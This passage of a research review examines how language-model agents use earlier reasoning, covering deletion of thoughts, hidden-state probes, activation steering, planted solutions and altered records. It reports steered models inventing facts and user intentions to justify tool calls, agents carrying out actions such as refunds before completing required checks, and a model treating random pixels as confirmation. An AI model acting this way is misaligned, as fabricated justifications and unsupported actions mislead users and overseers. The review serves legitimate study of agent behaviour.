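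Predictable text can also be useful to the model. In the file-lock task, a perfect reader could have predicted every correct note on a lock, yet the agents made far fewer errors when they wrote out their reasoning. The theorem limits how much information is lost by deleting a block, but not how much computation the model needs to reconstruct it.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of deleting reasoning on 80 tasks, 20 from each category. The table shows the average reward out of a maximum of 1.

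| What the software deleted | Code | Office | Security | Web | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.691 | 0.789 | 0.442 | 0.585 | 0.627 |
| All earlier thinking | 0.692 | 0.820 | 0.674 | 0.685 | 0.718 |
| Most predictable 80% of blocks | 0.639 | 0.811 | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.738 |
| Random 5% of tokens | 0.598 | 0.811 | 0.642 | 0.668 | 0.680 |
| Random 40% of tokens | 0.614 | 0.762 | 0.614 | 0.716 | 0.676 |

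Every kind of deletion raised the average, and selective deletion raised it most. But much of the improvement comes from the security tasks. Without them, the average for random 5% deletion is 0.693, almost the same as the 0.688 with nothing deleted. Full and selective deletion still have higher averages, at 0.732 and 0.743.

That advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues ran selective deletion on all 260 tasks. The overall reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, but only because the reward on security tasks rose by 0.229. Rewards fell by 0.064 on code tasks, 0.042 on office tasks and 0.022 on web tasks. Over the 200 tasks outside security, the average fell from about 0.765 to 0.721. The web result also went from a gain of 0.195 on 20 tasks to a small loss on 70, so the category scores in the smaller test are not reliable. Wang and colleagues give no error estimates for the rewards.

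The security gain is hard to explain as a benefit of forgetting. Deleting a random 5% of tokens raised the security score by 0.200, more than the 0.172 from deleting 40%, yet it would leave nearly all of the old reasoning readable. If the agent had been harmed by returning to an early doubt, for example, it could still do so. On a separate set of 40 tasks, Wang and colleagues compared selective deletion with 16 other ways of managing the prompt, including dropping old messages and summarising them. None of the 16 scored above 0.479 on security, compared with 0.641 for selective deletion and 0.446 for the unmodified agent. Perhaps the software that rewrote the thoughts changed something else about the prompt that mattered in security tasks. Wang and colleagues did not test this, for example by running the same software without deleting any text as a control.

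The amount of text deleted also poorly predicted how much text the agent processed. Randomly deleting 10% of the thoughts reduced the total input by 60.5%, deleting 20% reduced it by 44.0%, and deleting all of them reduced it by 63.6%. Removing a tenth of the thoughts can't shorten a prompt by more than half, so the runs must have become shorter or taken a different course. Wang and colleagues call this "trajectory amplification", meaning that a small edit changes an action, which changes everything after it. Ordinary variation between runs would also produce some of this irregularity.

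### When the latest thought is enough

To avoid these differences between whole runs, Wang and colleagues also continued an office task from the same intermediate state with different thoughts in the prompt each time. They scored the results with a set of rules.

| Earlier thoughts in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.872 |
| Only the latest | 0.872 |
| All except the latest | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

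The older thoughts raised the score by 0.085 when the latest thought was missing, but not when it was present. This would make sense if the agent had carried the important points forward into its latest thought. However, deleting all the thoughts scored 0.675 in this test and 0.815 in another that appears to use the same state. This 0.14 gap is larger than the loss from deleting the latest thought, so the scores support the general idea better than the exact ranking.

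Wang and colleagues propose that a thought becomes replaceable once the agent has recorded its result elsewhere. When the agent had already written the relevant code to disk, clearing its thoughts left the score unchanged at 0.759, though the agent wrote about two and a half times as much new reasoning. In ordinary runs, they looked for points where a plan or conclusion existed only in the agent's reasoning. After 67% of these points, the agent reconstructed something, reasoned further or changed its plan, compared with 36% of points where it had already recorded such results elsewhere. Because some tasks require more reasoning than others, they also compared points within the same tasks, where a gap of 20 percentage points remained (95% interval 1 to 37).

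Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *RECAP*, an agent framework in which the model divides a task into subtasks, and divides those further where necessary. When the agent finishes a subtask, the software repeats to the model its latest thought about the larger task and the list of remaining subtasks. The researchers tested variations of this with GPT-4o on one recipe that takes at least 23 steps in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen.

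| Variation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Repeat the latest thought | 80% |
| Repeat all the thoughts | 70% |
| Write no thoughts, only subtasks and actions | 60% |
| Leave the reasoning out when returning to a larger task | 55% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the first three results as comparable and the last as a significant decline. But the rates come in steps of five points, so each variation probably had about 20 runs. That would give each rate a standard error of roughly 10 points, and 60% and 55% would differ by a single run. The test is too small to show that repeating every thought hurts, and it is only weak evidence that repeating the latest one helps.

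The variations also differ less than their names suggest, because the agent's earlier replies remain in a shared conversation of up to 128 messages. A thought may therefore still be in the prompt when the reminder is left out. Zhang and colleagues report no significant loss when they stored fewer messages. That is plausible for a system that keeps restating its plan, but it doesn't show that an ordinary agent would do as well without those messages.

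### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the prompt or the environment still contains the information in the deleted thought. The secret word appeared only in the agents' reasoning, and agents without that reasoning nearly always failed. The file-lock agents had a complete list of events and could work through it again. MiniMax's results partly fit this pattern. A coding agent's edits stay in the repository, whereas a search agent may record its reasons for ruling out an answer only in its thoughts. This could explain why M2 lost more on BrowseComp than on SWE-bench Verified. It doesn't obviously explain the much larger loss on τ²-Bench, where the conversation and the tool results also stay in the prompt.

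Training may account for some of the rest. Given Qwen3's default chat template, the file-lock agent based on Qwen3-8B had probably been trained without its earlier reasoning in the prompt, whereas M2 had been trained with it. To separate the effect of missing information from that of an unfamiliar format, a developer could train two versions of the same model, one with its earlier reasoning in the prompt and one without, and test each in its own format. If the version without earlier reasoning did as well as the other, the losses that MiniMax measured would mostly reflect M2's training.

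Retained reasoning helped more in the longer file-lock episodes, but a very long task fills the prompt, and the developer has to delete something. In MiniMax's later BrowseComp tests, the software deleted all the model's replies and tool results once a search had used 30% of the maximum context. The newer model M2.7 scored 77.8 with this rule, so the agent could often succeed despite the deletion. MiniMax did not publish a comparison without the rule, so we don't know how the deletion affected the score.

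A thought about a game's secret word stays true because the word doesn't change, but other retained thoughts can become false, as the notes about locks did. Wang and colleagues' scoring rule can't catch this because it scores each thought only once, just after its step. For example, a retained thought that a test is failing stays in the prompt after a later edit makes the test pass. The software could delete a thought when a new observation contradicts it, but it would first have to recognise the contradiction, which Qwen3-8B often failed to do in the file-lock task.

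## Measurements inside the model

Most of the experiments so far changed the text in an agent's prompt and recorded what the agent did. Researchers can also examine the model's activations. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and its activations at one layer for one token form a *hidden state*, a list of several thousand numbers. Hidden states can show an influence too weak to change the next command, but it is difficult to tell whether that influence matters for what the agent does.

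### Comparing hidden states with and without a plan

Mehta and Datta wanted to know how long a plan written early in a task goes on affecting an agent's computation. They developed a method they call *replay pairing* and applied it to Llama-3.1-70B on 80 ALFWorld tasks:

1. The agent starts the task normally. Before its second action, a message asks it for a step-by-step plan. The request and the plan stay in the prompt for the rest of the run, which is version A.
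2. The software replays the same run without the request and the plan. This is version B, which otherwise contains the same observations, thoughts and actions.
3. Just before each of the agent's replies, the software records the hidden state of the last prompt token in both versions and compares the two.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular:

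contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

A contrast of zero means the plan did not change the direction of the hidden state. The agent writes its thought and its action in one reply, so the measurement comes before the current thought.

Before the plan, the two versions were practically identical, as expected. The contrast, averaged over 15 layers, was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar fall on 20 tasks, from 0.382 to 0.068.

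The comparison does not establish that the agent forgets its plan after one action, because the two prompts differ in more than the plan's content. Version A is longer, its later tokens sit at different positions, and the agent has just answered an extra request. An equally long exchange about something else might have moved the hidden state just as far, but Mehta and Datta did not run that control. As the run continues, both prompts gain the same new text and the extra exchange lies further back, which could shrink the difference in hidden state whether or not the agent keeps its plan.

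The replayed thoughts are a more serious problem. After the first action, version B contains the thought that the agent wrote in version A, where the plan was in its prompt. If that thought includes heating the apple and then putting it in the garbage can, both prompts now contain part of the plan. The contrast would then fall even if the agent still relied on the plan throughout the run. Replay pairing holds the earlier thoughts fixed, so it doesn't measure any influence the plan has through them.

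Removing the old reasoning from version B alone doesn't solve this. When the experimenters tried it with a reasoning model, the versions already differed before the plan appeared. They needed to edit both versions in the same way, but only five such runs survive, and the software that collected them is missing.

Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern in an exploratory set of 15 tasks, where its contrast grew over the run to about 0.13 by the last measured actions. The cause is unclear because the runs were longer and the model was different. Still, the result shows that a plan's influence does not always fade after one step.

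Mehta and Datta also tested whether the measured difference affects behaviour. They took the direction in which the plan shifted the hidden state and added it to the model's activations during 150 runs. Success rose from 54.7% to 56.0%, with a 95% interval for the change of −8.0 to +11.3 points. Adding the direction more strongly left success 3.3 points below the baseline. They therefore have no good evidence that shifting the hidden state in this direction helps the agent.

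A second analysis covered 31 runs that another model had labeled as departing from the agent's plan. In 74% of them, the contrast fell below 0.05 before the first labeled deviation. This is only weak evidence that the drop predicts deviation, because the contrast falls early in most runs and so would usually fall before a later deviation anyway.

A large contrast therefore shows that an earlier exchange changed the model's internal state, but not that it changed the action. An exchange with a small contrast may still be unsafe to delete, since a slight shift can change the action when the model is choosing between close options. Mehta and Datta warn developers about this, citing their own test of dropping old messages.

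### Copying from earlier replies

An agent can also depend too much on the wrong part of its history. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) use attention weights to trace what they call *conversational inertia*, in which agents imitate their own earlier replies instead of adapting to new observations.

When a model computes a token's hidden state, its *attention heads* assign weights to the preceding tokens, which determine how much information to blend in from each. Each head's weights add up to 1. Wan and colleagues averaged the weights over all heads in the final layer and added them up by type of text. As the record grew, the share of the weight on the agent's earlier replies rose steadily, while the share on the user messages, which contain the observations, stayed about the same.

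Each token in a new reply also tended to draw on tokens near the same position in earlier replies, so the tenth token tended to draw on tokens near the tenth position. This pattern appears as diagonal lines on a map of the attention weights. The experimenters measured it as the attention within five tokens of the matching position.

In Qwen3-8B, this diagonal band received about 2% of all attention, or roughly 22% of the 9% that went to earlier replies. These averages don't establish that attention is concentrated in the band, because it is up to eleven tokens wide. If a reply had 50 tokens, evenly spread attention would also put 22% of its weight there. The maps of individual runs are better evidence of the pattern. Some of the alignment may come from format, because replies that all begin with a thought and end with a command have similar words in similar places.

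The behavioural evidence for copying is stronger. Wan and colleagues placed agents at the same position in a maze, with the same goal and best route, and gave each one of two invented histories. In one, the last four moves were left, left, up and up, which led efficiently to the current position. In the other, they were right, left, right and left. Agents with the looping history did much worse over the next 60 steps. An agent that saw only its six latest rounds of observation and reply scored just 3.1. The invented moves had dropped out of its prompt after a few steps, so they could only have affected later steps through the agent's own moves, which continued the pattern.

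#### Is it just the length of the prompt?

A long prompt can lower a model's performance for reasons unrelated to copying. To separate the effect of length from that of copying, Wan and colleagues compared two ways of shortening the record. The *window* method always keeps the same number of recent rounds. The *clip* method lets the record grow to a limit and then cuts it back to the latest round. With suitable settings, both give the model the same amount of history on average. The table shows Qwen3-8B's mean score over eight environments, including ALFWorld, WebShop and the maze.

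| Average number of past rounds | Clip | Window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.7 | 64.0 |
| 5 | 68.8 | 64.2 |
| 6 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| 7 | 68.9 | 63.8 |

The standard errors are about 0.6 where reported, so the gap is probably real. The record's average length can't explain it. Always keeping the record short can't explain it either, because an agent that always saw exactly one past round scored 62.2. Periodically clearing the record seems to help in itself, which would make sense if the agent had been stuck in a pattern.

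The comparison is not fully decisive, though, because the clip method's record varies in length between one round and many, and an occasional very short prompt might help for some reason other than breaking a habit. The gain also depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini improved from 66.0 with the window to 71.1 with clipping, but Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 58.6 to 59.2.

Clearing the interaction history also removes evidence the agent could use. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62.0% of the time with its full history and 52.5% of the time with only the last six rounds.

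#### Training an agent to copy less

The second remedy changes the model. At a point in a run, the experimenters generated one action from the full record and another from roughly the last six rounds. When the two differed, they trained the model to prefer the action from the shorter record. They didn't need to know which action was better, because they assumed that the one from the full record showed more inertia.

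Training on 1,000 such pairs from each environment raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 68.9 to 72.5 with clipping and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full record. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.6 points with clipping and lost 0.4 with the full record. The training pairs came from the same eight environments as the tests, so some of Qwen3-8B's improvement may be due to practice at those tasks.

Training also reduced diagonal attention by more than 10%, a larger drop than in attention to earlier replies overall. Wan and colleagues consider this consistent with diagonal attention being harmful, but they explicitly do not claim to have proved that it causes the failures. Training can change many things in a model at once, and the drop in diagonal attention may result from less copying.

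A more basic limit of attention weights as evidence is that they measure how strongly a head draws on a token, but not which information it takes or whether that information changes the output. A token's hidden state also contains information from earlier tokens, so heavy attention to the current thought could bring in facts from the history, and attention to an old reply could bring in the observation that prompted it. Attention weights therefore can't separate the direct effect of the history from its effect through the thought.

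### Tool decisions before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used linear probes to test whether a model has chosen an action before it writes any reasoning. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a user's request and a list of tools. Each model could call a tool or respond without one. They trained the probes to predict that choice from the hidden state just before the first reasoning token.

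The probe ranked a randomly chosen tool call above a randomly chosen non-call more than 90% of the time for both models on both benchmarks, and more than 95% of the time in three of the four model-benchmark combinations. Its accuracy dropped shortly after the reasoning began, then rose to almost perfect by the end of the reasoning. The early prediction matched the final one in over 80% of cases.

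In the remaining cases, up to a fifth of the total, the early prediction was wrong or the reasoning changed the outcome. Much of the probe's accuracy could also come from detecting whether a suitable tool is available, rather than a choice the model has already made. A request for the weather nearly always leads to a tool call when a weather tool is listed, and no request can lead to one when there are no tools.

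To test for a causal role, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state before non-calls from the average before calls. They then *steered* the model, adding this difference to its activations to encourage a call or subtracting it to discourage one. The table gives the share of 100 test cases in which the strongest steering reversed the model's choice.

| Model and benchmark | Call → no call | No call → call |
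|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task never reversed a choice, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect. The signal the probe detects, or something close to it, can influence the action.

Steering also influenced the reasoning. In one case, the user asked to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it could not play music and told the user so. With steering towards a call, it reasoned that the user must have wanted the volume tool and set the volume to 100. In another case, the user asked for a salon in Pleasanton without naming the state. With steering against a call, the model treated the missing state as a problem, wrote nearly three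 times as much reasoning, and asked for more information instead of searching.

Two other models classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those, the reasoning included invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

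In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the cases where steering reversed the decision were those where the model had written more reasoning without steering, on average. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, reasoning without steering averaged 420 tokens in the cases where steering induced a call and 158 in the others. Steering probably worked best where the choice was already difficult.

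*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for answers to questions. Probes could predict the final answer from the model's activations before the reasoning began, and steering along the same direction changed the answer. The paper suggests that this direction represents task-relevant concepts that together determine the answer, rather than a dedicated "answer" feature. The same could be true of tool calls.

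### Readable information that the model does not use

The probes would have provided little evidence about what drives the choice without the steering results, because information can be present in a model's activations and have no effect on its output. In a test from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the trials in which the model had just given a wrong one, compared with about 2% expected by chance. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had removed some readable features from models without changing the models' behaviour.

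*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from certain tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations did change the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there.

A grid-world experiment shows both problems in an agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, the model that Okcu and colleagues used, on grids with the whole map in view. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the model's next move from its activations. The probe was correct 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. By the end of the reasoning,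 the model gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, so the probe sometimes missed a choice that the model had clearly made. The 41.5% may therefore understate how much the model had settled beforehand.

The same researchers could also read a rough map of the grid from a few formatting tokens just before the reasoning. But editing the activations at those tokens in a single layer did not affect the agent's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers edited every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action.

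A probe may also detect something other than the choice it appears to predict. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this in puzzles where the model names several candidates before choosing one. They trained probes just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate. The probes identified the candidate the model was about to mention 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. If the model had been about to mention its final answer, a high score would have looked like evidence of a decision, even though the probe was only detecting the next word.

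In an exploratory follow-up, Han and colleagues replaced the model's hidden state before one candidate with its hidden state before another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

Models may still decide early in other settings. With Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, Han and colleagues found that a probe could read the final answer more easily than the next option the model would mention, and could do so before the model had mentioned any option. The task, probe and model all differed from those in the first experiment, so the reason for the reversal is unknown.

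### An early choice and a decisive thought

The tool-call results and the file-lock swaps, in which the action followed whatever reasoning the experimenters supplied, can both be true. An agent's action can be predictable early and still change when its reasoning is replaced. The results would conflict only if early prediction showed that later reasoning could no longer change the action.

In the invented knife example, the history determines which thought the agent writes, and the thought determines the action. A probe that read the history's effect on the hidden state could therefore predict the action almost perfectly before the agent wrote anything. Swapping the thought would still raise the probability of putting down the unwashed knife from 0.05 to 0.80.

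Some of the steering results fit this account. The strongest steering reversed Qwen3-4B's choice on When2Call in 49% of calls and 62% of non-calls with reasoning, but in only 18% and 29% without it. If the reasoning only justified a choice already made, steering should have worked about as well without it. The invented justifications may therefore have helped produce the call. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the model while it was writing, so longer texts received more steering, which could account for part of the difference.

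The tasks also differ. One reading of the prompt often shows whether a request matches a tool, but whether a file is locked may depend on several earlier events. In the file-lock histories with a toggled lock, Mouseli and Moayedi found that Qwen3-8B without reasoning moved the locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked one in 4. With its own reasoning, the counts were 4 and 37. Reasoning reversed which file the model moved more often, so a correct early readout of the final command would have had to predict the result of that reasoning. Okcu and colleagues likewise found that the grid agent's preference settled only about halfway through its reasoning.

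The tool-call tasks also consist of a single request with no earlier observations or actions, so they show that a model can lean strongly towards an action before it reasons, but not that an interaction history caused this. A more direct test would use pairs of histories, as in the file-lock task, and steer the model only at the last token before its reasoning. The experimenter would then place the resulting thought in an unsteered run and force an action. If the action still changed, the early signal would be affecting it through the thought. If the action changed only when the steering stayed in place with the original thought, the signal would be affecting it without going through the thought.

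## How agents treat evidence in realistic tasks

In the file-lock task, the experimenters could change one lock value and keep everything else the same. That is much harder in a real code repository, where an agent may read dozens of files and take a different route each time. Researchers who study such tasks usually plant, remove or alter a piece of evidence, let the agent run normally, and check whether its behaviour changes. The agent writes its own thoughts throughout, so most of these experiments measure the total effect of the evidence.

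### Solutions planted in the environment

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to a task where the agent would probably come across it, a method they call *solution injection*. They used it on three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has varied command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified has real software bugs, and AppWorld has everyday jobs such as managing email and calendars through simulated apps. In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, they added a command to the program the agent uses to reach the apps, and the program's help page stated that this command returns the complete solution to the task.

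The experimenters recorded a *discovery* when a command's output showed the agent that the solution was there, and an *interaction* when any of the agent's commands referred to the solution, even just to read it. The table gives both as a share of runs, with ten runs per task. Command A Reasoning is a Cohere model that the experimenters had trained further on command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning |
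|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, discovery | 81.2% | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Terminal-Bench, interaction | 37.1% | 49.9% | 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, discovery | 98.2% | 53.4% | 93.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, interaction | 17.4% | 5.9% | 14.8% |
| AppWorld, discovery | 97.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| AppWorld, interaction | 0.5% | 0.3% | 6.3% |

The planted solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success on Terminal-Bench from 44.5% to 55.9%, but added only 2.6 points on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench Verified.

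In the two file-based benchmarks, a discovery may mean only that the agent saw a file name in a directory listing. Not opening solution.sh is a milder failure than reading the solution and disregarding it. On SWE-Bench Verified, though, a more explicit file name didn't make gpt-oss-120b follow up more often. It interacted with SOLUTION.sh in 8.4% of runs and with SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0%. The AppWorld result is the hardest to excuse, because the agent saw a help page that described exactly what the command did.

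Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents usually ignore the solutions they discover, even under the best settings. That is true of gpt-oss-120b, but on Terminal-Bench the other two models interacted with the solution in about 63% of the runs where they discovered it.

### Reasoning effort, tools, prompts and training

More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more likely to follow up on what it had seen. On Terminal-Bench, the share of discoveries that led to an interaction rose from 17.7% at low reasoning to 36.7% at medium and 45.7% at high. On SWE-Bench Verified, the share of all runs with an interaction rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, partly because the agent discovered the file much more often. On AppWorld, interactions stayed near zero at every setting. The Terminal-Bench result agrees with the file-lock experiments, where agents also used the record in their prompt better when they reasoned first.

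Giving the agent a file editor in addition to the command line had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate fell from 16.0% to 8.4% with one agent program, SWE-agent, and from 17.4% to 11.3% with another, Terminus. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing without first examining its surroundings. They also write that restricting the agent to the command line "roughly doubles" interaction. This matches the SWE-agent results, but in Terminus interaction rose by only about half for gpt-oss-120b and by an eighth for a version of Command A Reasoning. The SWE-agent comparison is also hard to interpret because the set-up barely worked without the editor, with gpt-oss-120b solving only 5.8% of the original tasks.

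The wording of the prompt also mattered. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 23.1% of runs with a basic prompt, 29.3% when the prompt also told it to explore, and 37.1% when the prompt told it to investigate every file it found. The Terminal-Bench figures in the table come from the last prompt. Even when told to investigate every file, gpt-oss-120b ignored the solution in more than half of the runs where it discovered it.

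The most directive prompt also had the highest success rate on the original tasks, at 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic prompt. Engländer and colleagues claim more broadly that the configurations with the most interaction also perform best on unmodified benchmarks. Their own results contradict this, because the editor increased success while reducing interaction.

The experimenters compared versions of Command A Reasoning trained on different tasks. The version trained on AppWorld solved 44.2% of AppWorld tasks with the planted solution, against 34.5% for the version trained on a broader range of command-line tasks, but it interacted with the solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). On SWE-Bench Verified, by contrast, a version trained on similar software-bug tasks interacted with the solution more often than the command-line version (21.5% against 14.8%). The experimenters did not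 report results for the model before this training, so it is unclear whether narrow training suppressed an existing tendency to investigate. They also tried three ways of training a model to use unexpected information, and none raised the interaction rate.

### Whether the agents chose not to use the solution

An agent might recognise a ready-made solution but leave it alone because it looks like a trap or using it would be cheating. To test this, Engländer and colleagues took the runs where the agent never interacted with the solution and used GLM-4.7 to review the agent's reasoning and actions in the three turns after each discovery.

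| Model and benchmark | Never mentioned the solution | Mentioned it, no plan to use it | Preferred its own approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | 50.0% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-Bench Verified | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | 78.3% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | 75.7% | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| GLM-4.7, SWE-Bench Verified | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
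| GLM-4.7, AppWorld | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The judge found no run in which the agent wrote that the solution might be a trap. In the remaining cases (at most 3.1%), the agent planned to look at the solution but didn't.

These labels cover only the reasons an agent wrote down. Hao and colleagues found that models rarely reported the hint that had changed their answers, so an agent may still have been reluctant without saying so, especially in the runs where gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution and moved on.

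Two other results are stronger evidence against deliberate refusal. When the experimenters put the Terminal-Bench solution in a file called README.md, which an agent has no reason to avoid, gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as with solution.sh. When they responded to the first discovery with a message asking the agent to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant, the interaction rate rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. A simpler explanation for this rise is that the agent had not considered the file, though it could also have taken the message as permission.

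The agents could use a solution when they were given one. gpt-oss-120b normally succeeded on 44.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 76.3% when the task prompt contained the solution's content and 61.7% when its first thought contained the same content. The smaller effect of the thought is unusual, since actions closely followed inserted reasoning in other experiments. It may be because the first thought is soon followed by others. If later actions mostly follow later thoughts, the solution would help only as long as the model kept repeating it in them. The experimenters did not test this.

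### Missing and altered records

An agent that ignores a planted file only misses a shortcut. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead studied actions that do harm when the evidence doesn't support them, such as refunding a charge. Before refunding a charge, the agent has to find the right one, verify that it is a duplicate and check that it qualifies for a refund. A program checks the tool calls to see whether the agent established each required fact before acting.

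The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two *harnesses*, the software that runs the agent and gives it tools. In tasks that called for a single action, 37% to 67% of the agents that acted did so without enough evidence, before they had completed the required checks. After completing the checks, nine of the ten combinations of model and harness carried out the task correctly at least 93% of the time.

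The experimenters tested how much the agents' actions depended on particular records by altering 43 of these tasks for three combinations. Making one decisive record unavailable lowered the rate of action by 37 to 45 percentage points, but the agents still acted in about half of the runs. In 22 of the tasks, the experimenters instead changed a field so that the record contradicted the action, for example by breaking one of its conditions, and this lowered the rate by 55 to 70 points.

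Agents acted despite the missing record in 66 runs, and in 65 of these they called the tool that should have supplied it. They also called that tool more often than when the record was available. This suggests that the agents did not simply fail to look. But some of the calls may have concerned other records or come after the action, so Lin and colleagues do not claim that every agent knew what was missing.

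Next, they kept the record unavailable and changed what else they told the agent. The table shows how many of the 43 tasks ended with an action.

| What the agent received | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| The relevant tool responses, already collected | 18 | 14 | 13 |
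| The requester's assurance that the record was fine | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Collecting the tool responses for the agent removed most of the need to search, but 13 to 18 runs still ended in an action the responses did not support. This resembles the file-lock result in which an accurate table of locks did not reduce violations. Of the three models, only Qwen3.8-Flash showed a reduction clearly larger than chance.

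The requester's assurance is the surprising row. The requester stated that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. One might expect this to persuade agents to act, but they acted much less. Lin and colleagues describe this as a stronger response to a conflicting claim than to absent evidence. Another possibility is that the claim drew attention to the particular record that was missing, which the general warning did not do. If so, the model may have needed a prompt to write a thought about the gap. The experiment recorded only behaviour, so it can't distinguish these explanations. (A run without an action is also not necessarily a refusal, since a few ended with invalid output.)

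Agents usually judged a proposed action better when they were given the evidence than when they had to find it themselves. On 100 single-action tasks, three combinations correctly approved a proposed action 95% to 99% of the time when given all the evidence, but completed the full task only 28% to 52% of the time. In a later comparison, the experimenters supplied the proposed action in both conditions, so the conditions differed only in whether the agent had to search for the evidence. The advantage of being given the evidence fell to between 5 and 22 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations with enough data, and reversed in the eighth. Much of the original gap probably came from having to construct and carry out the action.

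### Replacing the images a tool returns

Some models that answer questions about pictures can call a tool that crops and enlarges part of the image and returns the result as a new observation. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested whether the answers depend on these crops. They replaced each requested crop with one of the same shape from a random part of the picture. The table shows the results for six open models on V\*, a set of 191 questions about small visual details.

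| Model | Tool calls per question | Accuracy, real crops | Accuracy, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.0 | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 0.9 | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Thyme | 0.1 | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.1 | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.1 | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 2.1 | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes called the tool about once per question, yet its accuracy did not drop when the crops were random. Thyme's result is weak evidence because the model hardly ever called the tool.

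In one example, DeepEyes was asked what a glove was made of. It wrote that rubber seemed likely and zoomed in to confirm this, but the experimenters returned random coloured pixels. The model then wrote that the glove was indeed smooth and pliable, and answered rubber. It may have taken these details from the original picture, which was still in its prompt, but in its reasoning it treated the useless pixels as confirmation. In the same task, Mini-o3 recognised that a random crop had missed the glove and tried again.

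The last three models clearly reacted to the crops. They often identified a crop as the wrong part of the picture and called the tool again until they reached the limit of 12 calls, in many cases without giving an answer. When the experimenters forced an answer at the limit, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy recovered to 73.0%, still below the 84.2% it achieved with no tool. The irrelevant images therefore seem to have lowered its accuracy, as well as failing to provide useful detail.

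Wang and colleagues also measured the contribution of each crop. They stopped the model right after a tool call, supplied either the real crop or a random one, and forced an answer. They measured the model's preference for the correct answer as

g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

and defined the *visual evidence gain* of a call as g with the real crop minus g with the random crop. For DeepEyes, g rose by 0.412 on average after a call with the real crop and by 0.359 after the same call with a random crop, a visual evidence gain of only 0.053. Most of the apparent benefit of the call therefore did not depend on what the image showed. The average gain was 0.063 for Mini-o3 and 0.198 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

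A run counts as "Calling Without Looking" if the model was already nearly certain of the correct answer before its first call, or if none of its calls had a gain of at least 0.01. The label applied to 72.8% of DeepEyes's runs, 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 34.6% of Mini-o3's.

The label is misleading for Qwen3-VL-8B. Random crops lowered its accuracy by 60.7 points, but only 29.3% of runs fall outside this category, so random crops must also have caused errors in many runs inside it. The model often didn't need the crop to answer, but a wrong crop still affected its answers.

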